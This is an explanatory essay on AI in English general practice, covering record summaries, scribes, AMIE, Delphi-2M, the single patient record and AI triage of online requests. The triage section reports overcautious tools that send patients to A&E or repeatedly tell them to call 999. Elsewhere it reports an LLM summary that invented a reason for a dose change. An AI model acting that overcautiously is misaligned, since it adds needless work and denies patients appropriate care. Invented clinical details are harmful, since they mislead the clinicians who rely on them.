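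An algorithm that fits into existing work has done better. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a trial completed in 2021 with 120 American primary care teams and 22,641 patients. An algorithm checked patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Doctors diagnosed the problem in 2.1% of patients when they had the algorithm's results and 1.6% when they didn't, or one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect. But doctors already order ECGs, so having software read them too adds much less work than using a new device, and doctors with the algorithm's results didn't order significantly more heart scans.

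## Whether AI can build a history that lasts

Together, the notes from Colin's visits don't form a longitudinal history. They cover a knee problem and a cough, but don't mention his father's heart attack or that he has never had a cholesterol test. Software could help build that history by summarising the existing record before a visit, adding to the record from each conversation, or using the whole sequence of events to predict illness. A tool that does one of these well may be no help with the others.

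### Seventy invented patients

A GP record contains coded entries, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, and free text that can run to thousands of words. An LLM can turn all of it into a paragraph in seconds, given an instruction about what to write and for whom.

To test how good such summaries are, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had seven GPs write records for 70 fictional patients with ages and illnesses typical of England. Each record covered ten contacts over at least two years. GPT-4 and a GP who hadn't written the record each summarised it in about 100 words for a clinician about to see the patient. Three of the other GPs then scored both summaries against the full record, without being told which was which.

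The doctors' summaries did slightly better overall, scoring 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for GPT-4's. GPT-4's main weakness was padding. Raters agreed that there was nothing superfluous in 92% of ratings of the doctors' summaries, but in only 41% of ratings of GPT-4's. But GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important, and raters were more willing to accept its summaries without edits.

Whether a detail is relevant depends on why the patient has come. An old shoulder injury is worth mentioning if Colin can't lift his arm, but not if he has a cough. The instructions to GPT-4 and the doctors didn't include a reason for the visit, so a tool that could also read the booking request might do better.

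Raters found about as many mistakes in GPT-4's summaries (11) as in the doctors' (12). They called one of GPT-4's mistakes an invention because it said a doctor had raised a patient's dose of diabetes medicine when the diabetes got worse. The doctor had raised it because the patient was tolerating the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A mistake like this is hard to spot because it is plausible, and it could lead the next doctor to add a second drug.

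The seven doctors all co-wrote the study, and they correctly identified who had written a summary about 90% of the time, so they could have scored human work higher if they preferred it. The comparison also favoured the doctors because they took a median of seven minutes to read each record before writing. A GP with a ten-minute slot can't do that, so in a real surgery the alternative to an AI summary is often a quick skim of the record.

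GPT-4 took 16 seconds to summarise the notes. Few GPs can be spending seven minutes on this now, so a practice wouldn't necessarily save that much time per patient. The more likely benefit is a better-informed doctor. Shemtob told Pulse, in *ChatGPT could free up GP consultation time by summarising notes*, that routine use was "a way off", partly because practices are often small businesses without a cyber security expert. The study used GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, and current models would probably write more concise summaries.

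### Real records and what they leave out

A Dutch academic hospital tested summaries of real patients' records in April 2025. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries written for patients going home. The LLM's summaries were more concise than the doctors' and about as correct, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the LLM's, and nine of the LLM's (3.1%) were rejected. If GP summaries were rejected at the same rate, a practice with 10,000 patients would have about 300 bad summaries and no easy way to identify them.

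Choosing what to include is harder when summarising a GP record, which may cover fifty years, than when summarising one hospital stay. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes software that summarises the records of patients admitted with heart failure. The software first extracts the passages relevant to that disease, using a guide to what a summary should cover, and then writes the summary from those extracts. This should reduce padding, but someone has to know which disease to look for.

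A faithful summary of Colin's record doesn't help much with his cholesterol either, because the problem is something missing from the record. Software can look for missing tests if someone tells it to, but an ordinary database search can do that without an LLM.

### Adding to the record

A history can grow only if somebody records what is new at each visit, which AI scribes already do. *Use of artificial intelligence to transcribe and summarise general practice consultations* (2025) found that GPT-4 wrote reasonably complete and accurate summaries of 47 simulated consultations. Real consultations are harder to summarise, as the Dutch GPs found when their notes left out about a fifth of the examination findings.

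Suppose Colin mentions his father's heart attack while the doctor is bending his knee. A doctor typing from memory afterwards might leave it out, but a scribe could keep it, which would be a real gain for almost no effort. But it would probably go into the record as free text, which FIND FH, for example, doesn't read. The next search will still miss him unless someone also enters a code, or software enters one and a clinician checks it.

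A lasting history also preserves mistakes. If Luke Allen had signed his note about "salt" without noticing the error, the next AI summary could have repeated it, and a later doctor might have taken the repetition as confirmation. A reliable way to remove errors becomes more important the longer a history is kept.

### Three visits with the same actor

Google has tried to combine summarising and adding in AMIE, its research system for medical conversations. The version that Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* keeps its notes between visits and updates them when the patient returns. A second component takes the notes, retrieves relevant clinical guidelines (about six on average) and rewrites the patient's care plan, citing guidelines for many of its recommendations.

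Palepu and colleagues tested AMIE on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Actors in Canada and India played every case twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care doctors. At the later visits the actors brought new symptoms, test results or reactions to treatment. Specialists then rated AMIE's and the doctors' plans without knowing whose they were.

AMIE's plan was judged appropriate in 88% of first visits, compared with 74% for the doctors. There was no significant difference at the second and third visits. AMIE's treatment plans were more likely throughout to be precise, giving details such as the drug, the dose and how long to take it (91% against 70% at the third visit).

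The researchers suggest that such a system might one day be "a point of continuity" where patients see a different clinician each time. That would be valuable, but the experiment didn't test it. Each doctor saw the same actor at all three visits, so AMIE was compared with doctors who had some continuity themselves. To learn whether AMIE's notes can provide continuity when the doctor changes, researchers would need to send the same patient to three different doctors, with and without the notes.

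The test of memory was also easy. The scripted visits were weeks or months apart, but the real gap was about two days, which Palepu and colleagues say probably helped the doctors. Each case also stuck closely to the patient's main complaint, so AMIE followed one illness from start to finish. Colin needs someone to see how his knee, his cough and his father are connected.

The work has since appeared in Nature (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026). The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* includes a sample plan for a man who may have a phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour that can run in families. The researchers note that AMIE's plan was detailed but left out genetic testing, which might have been appropriate.

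### Predicting the next illness

FAMCAT looks for one disease using ten facts. Newer models estimate the risk of many diseases at once from the whole sequence of a person's diagnoses. A well-known example is Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). They adapted the design of GPT-2, an early LLM, and trained the model on the histories of about 400,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Delphi-2M learned which diagnosis tends to come next, and how soon, for more than 1,000 diseases, much as an LLM learns which word tends to come next.

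Delphi-2M is moderately accurate. Between two people of the same sex and similar age, it gave the higher risk to the one who later developed a given disease about 76% of the time, averaged across diseases. Guessing would score 50%. When the researchers ran it on the records of 1.9 million Danes without retraining it, the figure fell to about 67%.

UK Biobank's volunteers joined in middle age and tend to be healthier and better off than the general population, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for other patients. The study only compared the forecasts with what later happened to people. No doctor acted on the forecasts, so the study can't show that using them prevents anything.

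The larger difficulty for Colin is that his medical history is so short. Delphi-2M uses past diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking, but not family history or cholesterol. With so few diagnoses recorded, it would estimate his risk as roughly that of an average man of 47 with his weight and habits. A man's record may be nearly empty because he is healthy or because he avoids doctors, and the model can't easily distinguish the two.

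Such projects also attract criticism over their use of patients' data and the strength of their evidence. The campaign group medConfidential alleges in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that claims of success for one flagship model trained on patient records lack evidence. That is an opponent's view, but asking for evidence of benefit is reasonable.

### One record for each patient

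In England, a lasting history could be kept in the government's planned single patient record, which would bring together information from GPs, hospitals and social care. According to the government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), the record would connect existing systems where possible rather than replace them. By March 2027 clinicians should have better access to the records of at least 80% of patients. All patients should be able to see a core set of their data in the NHS App from 2028, and the full range by 2030. Maternity care and frailty come first, so other patients will have to wait for much of it.

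The single patient record doesn't yet have a legal basis. The Health Bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by late October 2026, when The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) called for further scrutiny and amendment. On 1 December, PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) still argued that the bill should include patient rights and open standards.

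Much of the argument is about control. GPs are currently responsible for the data in their patients' GP records. Under the bill, the health secretary is expected to become the data controller for the single record, deciding how and why it is used. In polling by The Health Foundation, a British charity, 68% of people trusted GP practices with their health data and 33% trusted the national government. The bill also leaves it to later regulations to set patients' rights to opt out or restrict access. Pulse reports that the bill would require GPs to share their data, and that critics object to the proposed penalties for refusing.

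Patients who don't trust the record may tell their doctor less, which would leave gaps in the history. Katie Bramall, chair of the BMA's GP committee, wants patients to be able to see in the NHS App who has opened their record and why. She also says that hospital staff can already view the live GP record, and that the government should explain why it needs another system.

The single record would help most when a patient moves between organisations. If Colin had his cholesterol tested at a pharmacy or saw a hospital specialist about his knee, any clinician treating him could find the result. It would help him less within his own practice, where the clinicians already share a record but nobody has added his father's heart attack to it. The government says that patients will "over time" be able to add information to the single record, so Colin might eventually add the heart attack himself,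 if something prompted him to.

A GP who had treated both men would not need the son to tell her about his father's heart attack. She remembers the whole family, while a patient record covers only one patient. The NHS may well have a good account of the heart attack in the father's record, but using it to alert his son would raise hard questions about confidentiality.

### A history the doctor may never see

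Many patients don't have to wait for the government, because consumer chatbots can remember what users tell them. In *Post-Turing clinical relationships* (British Journal of General Practice, 2026), Phillips and Rudland argue that some patients, especially younger ones, are forming lasting relationships with these systems. People ask them about symptoms, sleep, medicines and anxiety at midnight or on the bus. Each exchange is small, but together they can give a sense of continuity that the health service struggles to provide.

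In one respect, a chatbot may keep a better history than the practice does. If Colin grumbles to it about his knee every few weeks, it can build up a record of good and bad days that no GP would have. He might also mention his father, because the conversation has no time limit. Over the years, the chatbot could gather information about him that his doctor doesn't have.

Phillips and Rudland warn that AI systems may hold long patient narratives that clinicians never fully see. By the time Colin books an appointment, the chatbot may have persuaded him that his knee problem is arthritis, or that his chest pain is indigestion, in which case he will describe his symptoms to fit that diagnosis. He is also less likely to question a chatbot's mistake than a search engine's, because he has come to trust the chatbot.

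Colin would then have two histories, each with gaps that the other could fill, and either could be wrong. A practice could ask him to bring a summary from his chatbot, but someone would have to read it, and a clinician couldn't easily tell what he had said from what the chatbot had inferred.

Phillips is a medical student who used to work for IBM, and Rudland is a visiting professor of digital health. They present an argument rather than a survey, so we can't tell from it how common these relationships are. But they raise the possibility, which the debate over continuity tends to overlook, that some patients may get part of the relationship from software, as well as the information.

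### How much of continuity is information

A record can pass on only the part of continuity's benefit that comes from information. Nobody knows how large that part is.

Missing information harms patients. The government's fact sheet cites a 2025 report on 611 women who died during pregnancy or in the year after. The report found that fragmented care and poor communication, which often kept critical information from being shared, were a significant factor in nearly half of the deaths. A complete record might have helped some of those women even if they never saw the same doctor twice.

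The best evidence that seeing a regular doctor offers more than access to the patient's record comes from the English study by Kajaria-Montag and colleagues. Patients who saw their regular doctor went about 18% longer before their next visit than those who saw another doctor in the same practice. Both doctors would normally have had the same electronic record, so access to it probably doesn't explain the difference.

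But if it takes seven minutes to absorb two years of notes, most doctors who don't know the patient won't have done so, even if they have access to the record. A good AI summary could solve that problem. The regular doctor may also know things she never wrote down, such as that Colin plays down pain or that his marriage is in trouble. A scribe might record a little of this over the years, though patients may not want all of it in a file that thousands of people could open.

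Trust and responsibility are harder to transfer. Colin may tell a locum less than he would tell his own doctor, however good the summary is, and the locum has less reason to chase his blood test. Phillips and Rudland think that patients can develop a kind of working alliance with a chatbot, so trust may not need a human. Responsibility is different because a chatbot doesn't have to answer for what happens to Colin.

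The Health Foundation asks whether reading a patient's full longitudinal record beforehand would change the nature of a consultation. A trial could test this and separate the effect of having the information from the effect of knowing the patient. Practices would randomly book patients with their regular doctor or another one, and randomly decide whether that doctor got a checked AI summary of the whole record. Researchers could randomise patients individually because a summary of one patient's record gives the doctor no information about the next patient, whereas a lesson learned from decision support can carry over.

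The results might look like this:

| Invented example: average days until the next visit | Ordinary record | Record with AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Another doctor | 100 | 106 |
| Regular doctor | 118 | 120 |

With the ordinary record, the regular doctor is 18 days ahead. The summary lets the other doctor make up six of those days, so about a third of the advantage comes from information already in the record. When both doctors have the summary, the regular doctor is still 14 days ahead, and better summaries can't close that gap.

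Two more groups would help to explain the gap. In one, the regular doctor would spend a few minutes recording what she knows about the patient for the doctor taking the appointment. If that closed most of the gap, the new doctor had lacked unwritten knowledge, which software might help to collect. In the other, the new doctor would learn before the visit that she was now the patient's permanent doctor. If she then did much better, responsibility explained the gap, and a practice could provide it without any AI by changing how it assigns patients. If neither made much difference, the most likely explanation would be trust that takes years to build.

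Longer gaps between visits aren't always good, since a patient who felt dismissed might stay away too. The researchers would also need to count emergency visits and missed diagnoses, and to ask patients whether they had held anything back. A year or two might be enough to measure those outcomes, but detecting an effect on deaths would take far longer and require many more patients.

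## Whether AI at the front door cuts or adds work

Colin needs an appointment before a good record can help with his knee. He will increasingly request one through an online form, which the government wants AI to handle first. This could reduce his practice's work by sending some patients elsewhere and the rest to the right clinician, but it could also add work by bringing in requests that patients would not have phoned about.

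### From the form to the appointment

Suppose Colin opens his practice's online form at nine in the evening. The practice uses Patchs, a system that Moschogianis, Darley and colleagues studied at 14 English practices in 2020 and 2021 for *Seven Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care Electronic Visits*. Colin picks a type of request, such as a new health problem or a prescription, and answers open questions in his own words. Staff read his answers and message him, call him or arrange a visit within the practice's time limit, which might be 48 working hours.

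A form like this doesn't need AI. In AI triage, software also suggests how urgent the request is and who should handle it. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that combine fixed clinical rules with machine learning and may also draw on the patient's record and the practice's capacity. If Colin wrote that he had chest pain, a rule might trigger advice to call an ambulance. Because he writes that his knee has ached for a month, a model trained on earlier requests might mark his request as routine and suggest a physiotherapist. A member of staff then accepts or changes the suggestion, and Colin gets a text message with a time.

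Some products leave staff less to do. Rapid Health's Smart Triage lets patients request and book an appointment in the NHS App at any hour, according to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*.

Because triage takes fewer questions than a diagnosis, these tools are even less likely than AMIE to ask about Colin's father.

### Three times as many requests

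*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that English practices received about 2.7 million online requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 9.5 million for that month, even though three suppliers sent incomplete data.

Most of this rise could have happened without more people asking for help. People who used to ring may now fill in a form, and since 1 October 2025 practices have had to keep their forms open throughout working hours. The figures also cover more patients than they used to. In February 2026 requests were 85% higher than a year earlier, but NHS England puts the rise at 53.4% per 1,000 patients, which implies the data covered about a fifth more people. 3.4 million of July's 9.5 million requests were administrative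 or of unknown type.

There is little sign, though, that online forms are simply replacing phone calls. Practices took 31 million calls in October 2025 (NHS England, 2025) and 29.2 million the following February. Because October had 23 working days and February only 20, calls per working day rose from about 1.35 million to 1.46 million, while online requests also rose. This is weak evidence of new demand, because coughs are common in February and the telephone data may have become more complete.

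*Online Consultations in English General Practice*, an independent analysis of NHS data from about 6,000 practices, concludes that online forms ease the 8am rush on the phones but that total morning demand rises. A companion page, *Does online consultation end the 8am rush?*, compares telephone calls. The median was eight requests a day in the third of practices that used forms least and 144 in the third that used them most. But practices may turn to online forms because they are already under pressure, so comparing practices at one point in time can't establish that the forms created the demand.

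Even a real increase in requests could be good or bad. Moschogianis and colleagues point out that easier contact may create demand or reveal needs that patients had been putting up with. If Colin mentions his knee only because the form is open at nine in the evening, the practice has one more request to deal with, but he may have needed help a year ago.

### One practice in Sussex

The government plans to meet patient demand with My NHS GP, an AI triage tool for the NHS App. Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand* reports that Liz Clow, NHS England's digital products director, said "the money isn't there" to meet that demand in the old ways.

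After asking its questions, which may include a request for a photo, the tool writes a summary. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), a clinician reviews this before the practice phones or texts the patient. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* differs slightly, describing a tool that either directs patients to a service or gives clinicians the information to prioritise them. If a clinician reviews every summary, they can catch mistakes, but the practice saves less work.

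NHS England tested the app's AI triage tool at Wealden Ridge, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients. It reports that 29% fewer people queued on the phone and that patients were as satisfied as before. According to Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, NHS England has not published how many people used the tool, whether they had moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall.

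Without those figures, the 29% is very weak evidence about workload. Suppose 100 people used to queue by phone each morning and 71 do now. If the other 29 use the app, the practice still has 100 requests. If 45 people use the app, including 16 who would never have bothered to queue, it has 116. The phone queue is 29% shorter in both cases. A shorter queue still helps the people in it, including those who can't use an app.

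The BMJ Group opinion article *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* contrasts the rollout with how the NHS adopts new medicines, which normally need randomised trials and an assessment of their value first. The comparison is fair, though a trial of a triage tool has to follow whole practices, because the tool can affect people who never use it. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI triage, none of which tested it on real patients' data in general practice. Nineteen used patient data from hospitals or emergency departments, and the three in primary care used invented cases or interviews.

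Shaw and colleagues are evaluating AI triage in the NHS and expect to finish at the end of January 2027, about halfway through the tool's first year of expansion. Their work relies on interviews, workshops and existing evidence, and should help explain why a tool succeeds or fails at a practice. NHS England could measure the tool's effect on workload by randomly choosing which practices get it first. The tool is due to reach 200,000 patients in the first year, equivalent to about 20 average-sized practices. That may be too few to detect a small effect, but the national rollout will involve thousands of practices.

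### How triage could save work

The simplest way to save work is to redirect patients who don't need the practice. A pharmacist can treat many minor problems, and some need only advice. The Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing the NHS for the AI Era*, which argues for AI triage, says that up to three-quarters of people don't know what level of care they need. Staff in the study by Moschogianis and colleagues thought redirection would be especially useful for patients who keep returning with problems that don't need a doctor.

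Triage can also get patients to the right clinician first time. If Colin sees a GP who refers him to the practice's physiotherapist, he has used two appointments when one might have been enough. Software could move an urgent request to the top of the list, or ask for a photo of a rash so that staff don't have to phone for one. Clinicians told Moschogianis and colleagues that they were doing this sorting themselves.

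All these savings depend on the software being right about what the patient needs. Alamoudi and colleagues report good accuracy in controlled tests, mostly outside general practice. Shaw and colleagues put the accuracy of digital symptom checkers at roughly 48% to 90%, depending on how patients report their symptoms and how the tool interprets them.

### How it could make more

Staff have to read the online forms. The July figures come to about 69 online requests per practice each working day, 44 of them clinical. If reading and routing a clinical request takes two minutes, which is only a guess, the clinical requests take up nearly an hour and a half of staff time a day. Pulse reports that GP leaders have warned this work leaves staff able to offer fewer face-to-face appointments. AI could cut the reading time, but only if staff trust it enough not to read every request themselves.

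In a BMA survey after the October 2025 change, 55% of practices reported a negative effect on patient care, according to Healthcare Management's *Almost every GP offering online access*. The BMA was in dispute with the government over the change at the time, and the survey was about online access in general rather than AI.

Cautious advice can also add work. Benjamin Brown, a Manchester GP, told Vickers in *How AI Is Changing Britain's GP Surgeries* that developers can make a triage model more or less sensitive, and that an oversensitive one might send everyone to A&E. If ten of every 1,000 people who fill in the form need emergency care, the software might find eight of them at one setting and wrongly send 20 other people to hospital. At a more cautious setting, it might find nine and wrongly send 100. The 80 extra unnecessary trips may be worth it if the ninth patient would otherwise have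 died, but the hospital has to see all 80 people.

This already happens without LLMs. Shaw and colleagues note that NHS 111, the national advice line, may send people to a higher level of care than they need when it has limited information. James Murphy, a GP in Buckinghamshire, told Vickers that patients complain his practice's digital triage tool repeatedly tells them to call 999.

A good GP makes fewer referrals by accepting some risk. Another GP, Jethro Hubbard, argues that AI tends to avoid risk. He compares it with practices that rely heavily on other health professionals, where he says patients come back a couple more times because nobody wants to take responsibility. This is his impression, but *Experiences of access to general practice in England* (Sinnott, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 41 patients and carers and 29 practice staff in 2023, also found that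 the other professionals often told patients to see a GP anyway. Sending Colin to a physiotherapist saves a GP appointment only if the physiotherapist can treat him without then sending him to a GP.

Software that gives Colin the next free slot could also lead him to book another appointment sooner than if he had seen his usual GP. A developer could set it to look for a slot with that GP first, but Colin would then wait longer to be seen.

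### Patients who arrive with a diagnosis

Some of the extra work comes from chatbots the practice didn't choose. Pulse reports that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, has warned that GPs increasingly have to start consultations by "undoing" incorrect information from AI. The doctor has to find out why the patient believes the information before she can explain what else the problem might be.

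Doctors may not realise that a patient has consulted AI. In InSight+'s *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026), Emily Kirkpatrick, an Australian GP and academic, says she can remember only one patient who mentioned it without being asked. That patient had shown ChatGPT photos of a mark on their skin, and it had correctly advised them to see their GP and ask about a biopsy. Kirkpatrick suggests asking patients directly. David Fraile-Navarro, who trained as a GP and researches generative AI, recommends reading the conversation with the patient to see what they typed and where the chatbot went wrong.

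This is sensible advice, but reading a long chat could easily take two of Colin's ten minutes. Reading it may save time later if it settles a worry he would otherwise have come back about. The patient with the skin lesion made the kind of appointment a practice should want. None of these doctors gives figures for how much time AI diagnoses add or save.

AI also makes it easier to write to the practice afterwards. *‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI* (Pye, 2026) reports on guidance from GPs in Gloucestershire warning that chatbots can make complaints longer, add untrue details and cite laws that don't apply. Staff may then have to call the patient to find out what happened. But some of those patients might not have managed to complain without help, and their complaints may be justified.

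### What happened after the tools came in

To learn whether AI triage reduces work, researchers would need to count all appointments, referrals and emergency visits before and after practices adopted it, and compare the changes with those in practices without it. According to Alamoudi and colleagues, studies usually measure whether the software agrees with clinicians, and leave out avoidable emergency visits and harm. They cite a Brazilian system that made specialist referrals more appropriate, but it sorted referrals that doctors had already made.

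The most impressive British figures are for Smart Triage. Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* reports that at practices using it, average waits fell from 11 days to three and peak-time calls fell by 47%. The figures draw partly on an independent evaluation by a regional NHS innovation body. But practices often reorganise their appointments when they install new triage software, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. We also can't tell from shorter waits whether staff did less work or whether more patients ended up in hospital.

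Babylon's GP at Hand, which opened to NHS patients in London in 2017, is an earlier example of the same problem. Patients left their own practice to join it. They could describe their symptoms to a chatbot and usually saw a GP by video, often within hours. In its independent evaluation of 2019, Ipsos MORI found that the service's patients were younger and healthier than other patients but used services more than expected for people like them.

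That result could mean that easy access creates demand, or that the people who switched were those who wanted to see a doctor often. Since the chatbot came with quick video appointments, we can learn little about AI itself from the higher use. GP at Hand showed that a digital service can attract patients who are cheaper to look after, leaving other practices with the rest, as Kajaria-Montag and colleagues warn. My NHS GP shouldn't have that effect, because patients stay with their own practice.

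### Who gets left out

Patients worry about choosing the wrong words. One 73-year-old man told Moschogianis and colleagues that someone having a heart attack might describe it badly and the AI might tell them to rest at home. A receptionist on the phone could hear that the caller was struggling for breath. People who write poor English, or who describe pain differently from the patients in the training data, are at greater risk. But AI can converse in many languages, which most receptionists can't.

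Online forms already exclude some patients. Sinnott and colleagues found that the most digital practices restricted other ways of booking. One patient in their study, who had poor eyesight and coordination, described making mistakes on a phone. Shaw and colleagues mention forms that time out before people finish them. NHS England promises that patients will still be able to phone or visit. It also offers help with the app in libraries (*The NHS App from digital front door to lifelong companion*).

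The available figures by group cover only how much people use online forms. In *Online Consultations in English General Practice*, practices in the most deprived areas received about 20% fewer online requests per 1,000 patients than those in the least deprived. At practices where more than a quarter of patients were over 65, the median was 55 requests per 1,000 in February 2026, compared with 96 where the share was close to average and 77 at practices with the youngest patients. These figures are for whole practices, so they don't show which patients sent the requests. People who don't use the form may be phoning instead, and they would then lose out only if the practice answers online requests first.

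We know much less about whether AI triage is equally accurate for different groups. Alamoudi and colleagues found that few studies report results by age, ethnicity, language or income. They suggest setting limits in advance, for example that the share of urgent cases the software catches shouldn't differ by more than five percentage points between groups. If it caught 90% among native English speakers and 80% among others, the developer would have to investigate. Vickers reports that Brown, one of the four researchers, has co-founded a company that builds clinical AI, so he is asking for stricter tests of products like his own.

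Hubbard fears a "two-tier NHS" in which the lucky see one of the remaining clinicians and others pay to go private. Colleagues of his in private practice hear from patients who just want to speak to a GP. The fear is plausible, because people with money can pay for a private GP if they dislike the software, and a warehouse worker like Colin probably can't. But the 8am phone queue is unfair too, because it suits people who are free to wait on hold then, and Colin may be at work. If the app handles simple requests well, poorer patients could find it easier to see a doctor, provided the practice keeps the freed appointments for people who need them and doesn't cut the number of doctors.

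The public is divided on the tool. In a Health Foundation survey, 49% said they would be willing to use My NHS GP.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose Colin writes that his calf is swollen as well as his knee. The software marks the request as routine, a member of staff agrees, and Colin turns out to have a blood clot. According to Shaw and colleagues, British rules as of July 2026 generally make the healthcare organisation, here Colin's practice, liable for clinical decisions. If the software had told Colin to rest at home and no member of staff had seen his answers, it is unclear how the practice, the developer and the regulator would share responsibility. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep a clinician involved, but doing so limits how much work AI can save.

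The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. This should cover software that judges symptoms but may not cover software that only passes on a form. Companies generally declare for themselves that class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, meet the requirements, but an outside body must check devices in higher classes. The MHRA can audit a company's evidence, but Brown, talking mainly about AI scribes, told Vickers that some companies avoid the rules by saying their product isn't a medical device. NHS England says scribes that write summaries should be registered in at least class I.

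In 2018, the GP Margaret McCartney criticised an AI app, writing that there was "no clear regulator, no clear trial process" and no clear accountability. A regulator now says AI is within its remit, but in a survey for the national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, reported by HTN, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework ensures safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient.

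Approval before launch isn't enough, because a triage tool may become less accurate as its patients change or the developer updates it. Alamoudi and colleagues want developers and health services to keep checking its accuracy for each patient group after launch and to record incidents. In the commission's survey, 65% of respondents also wanted more monitoring of products already in use.
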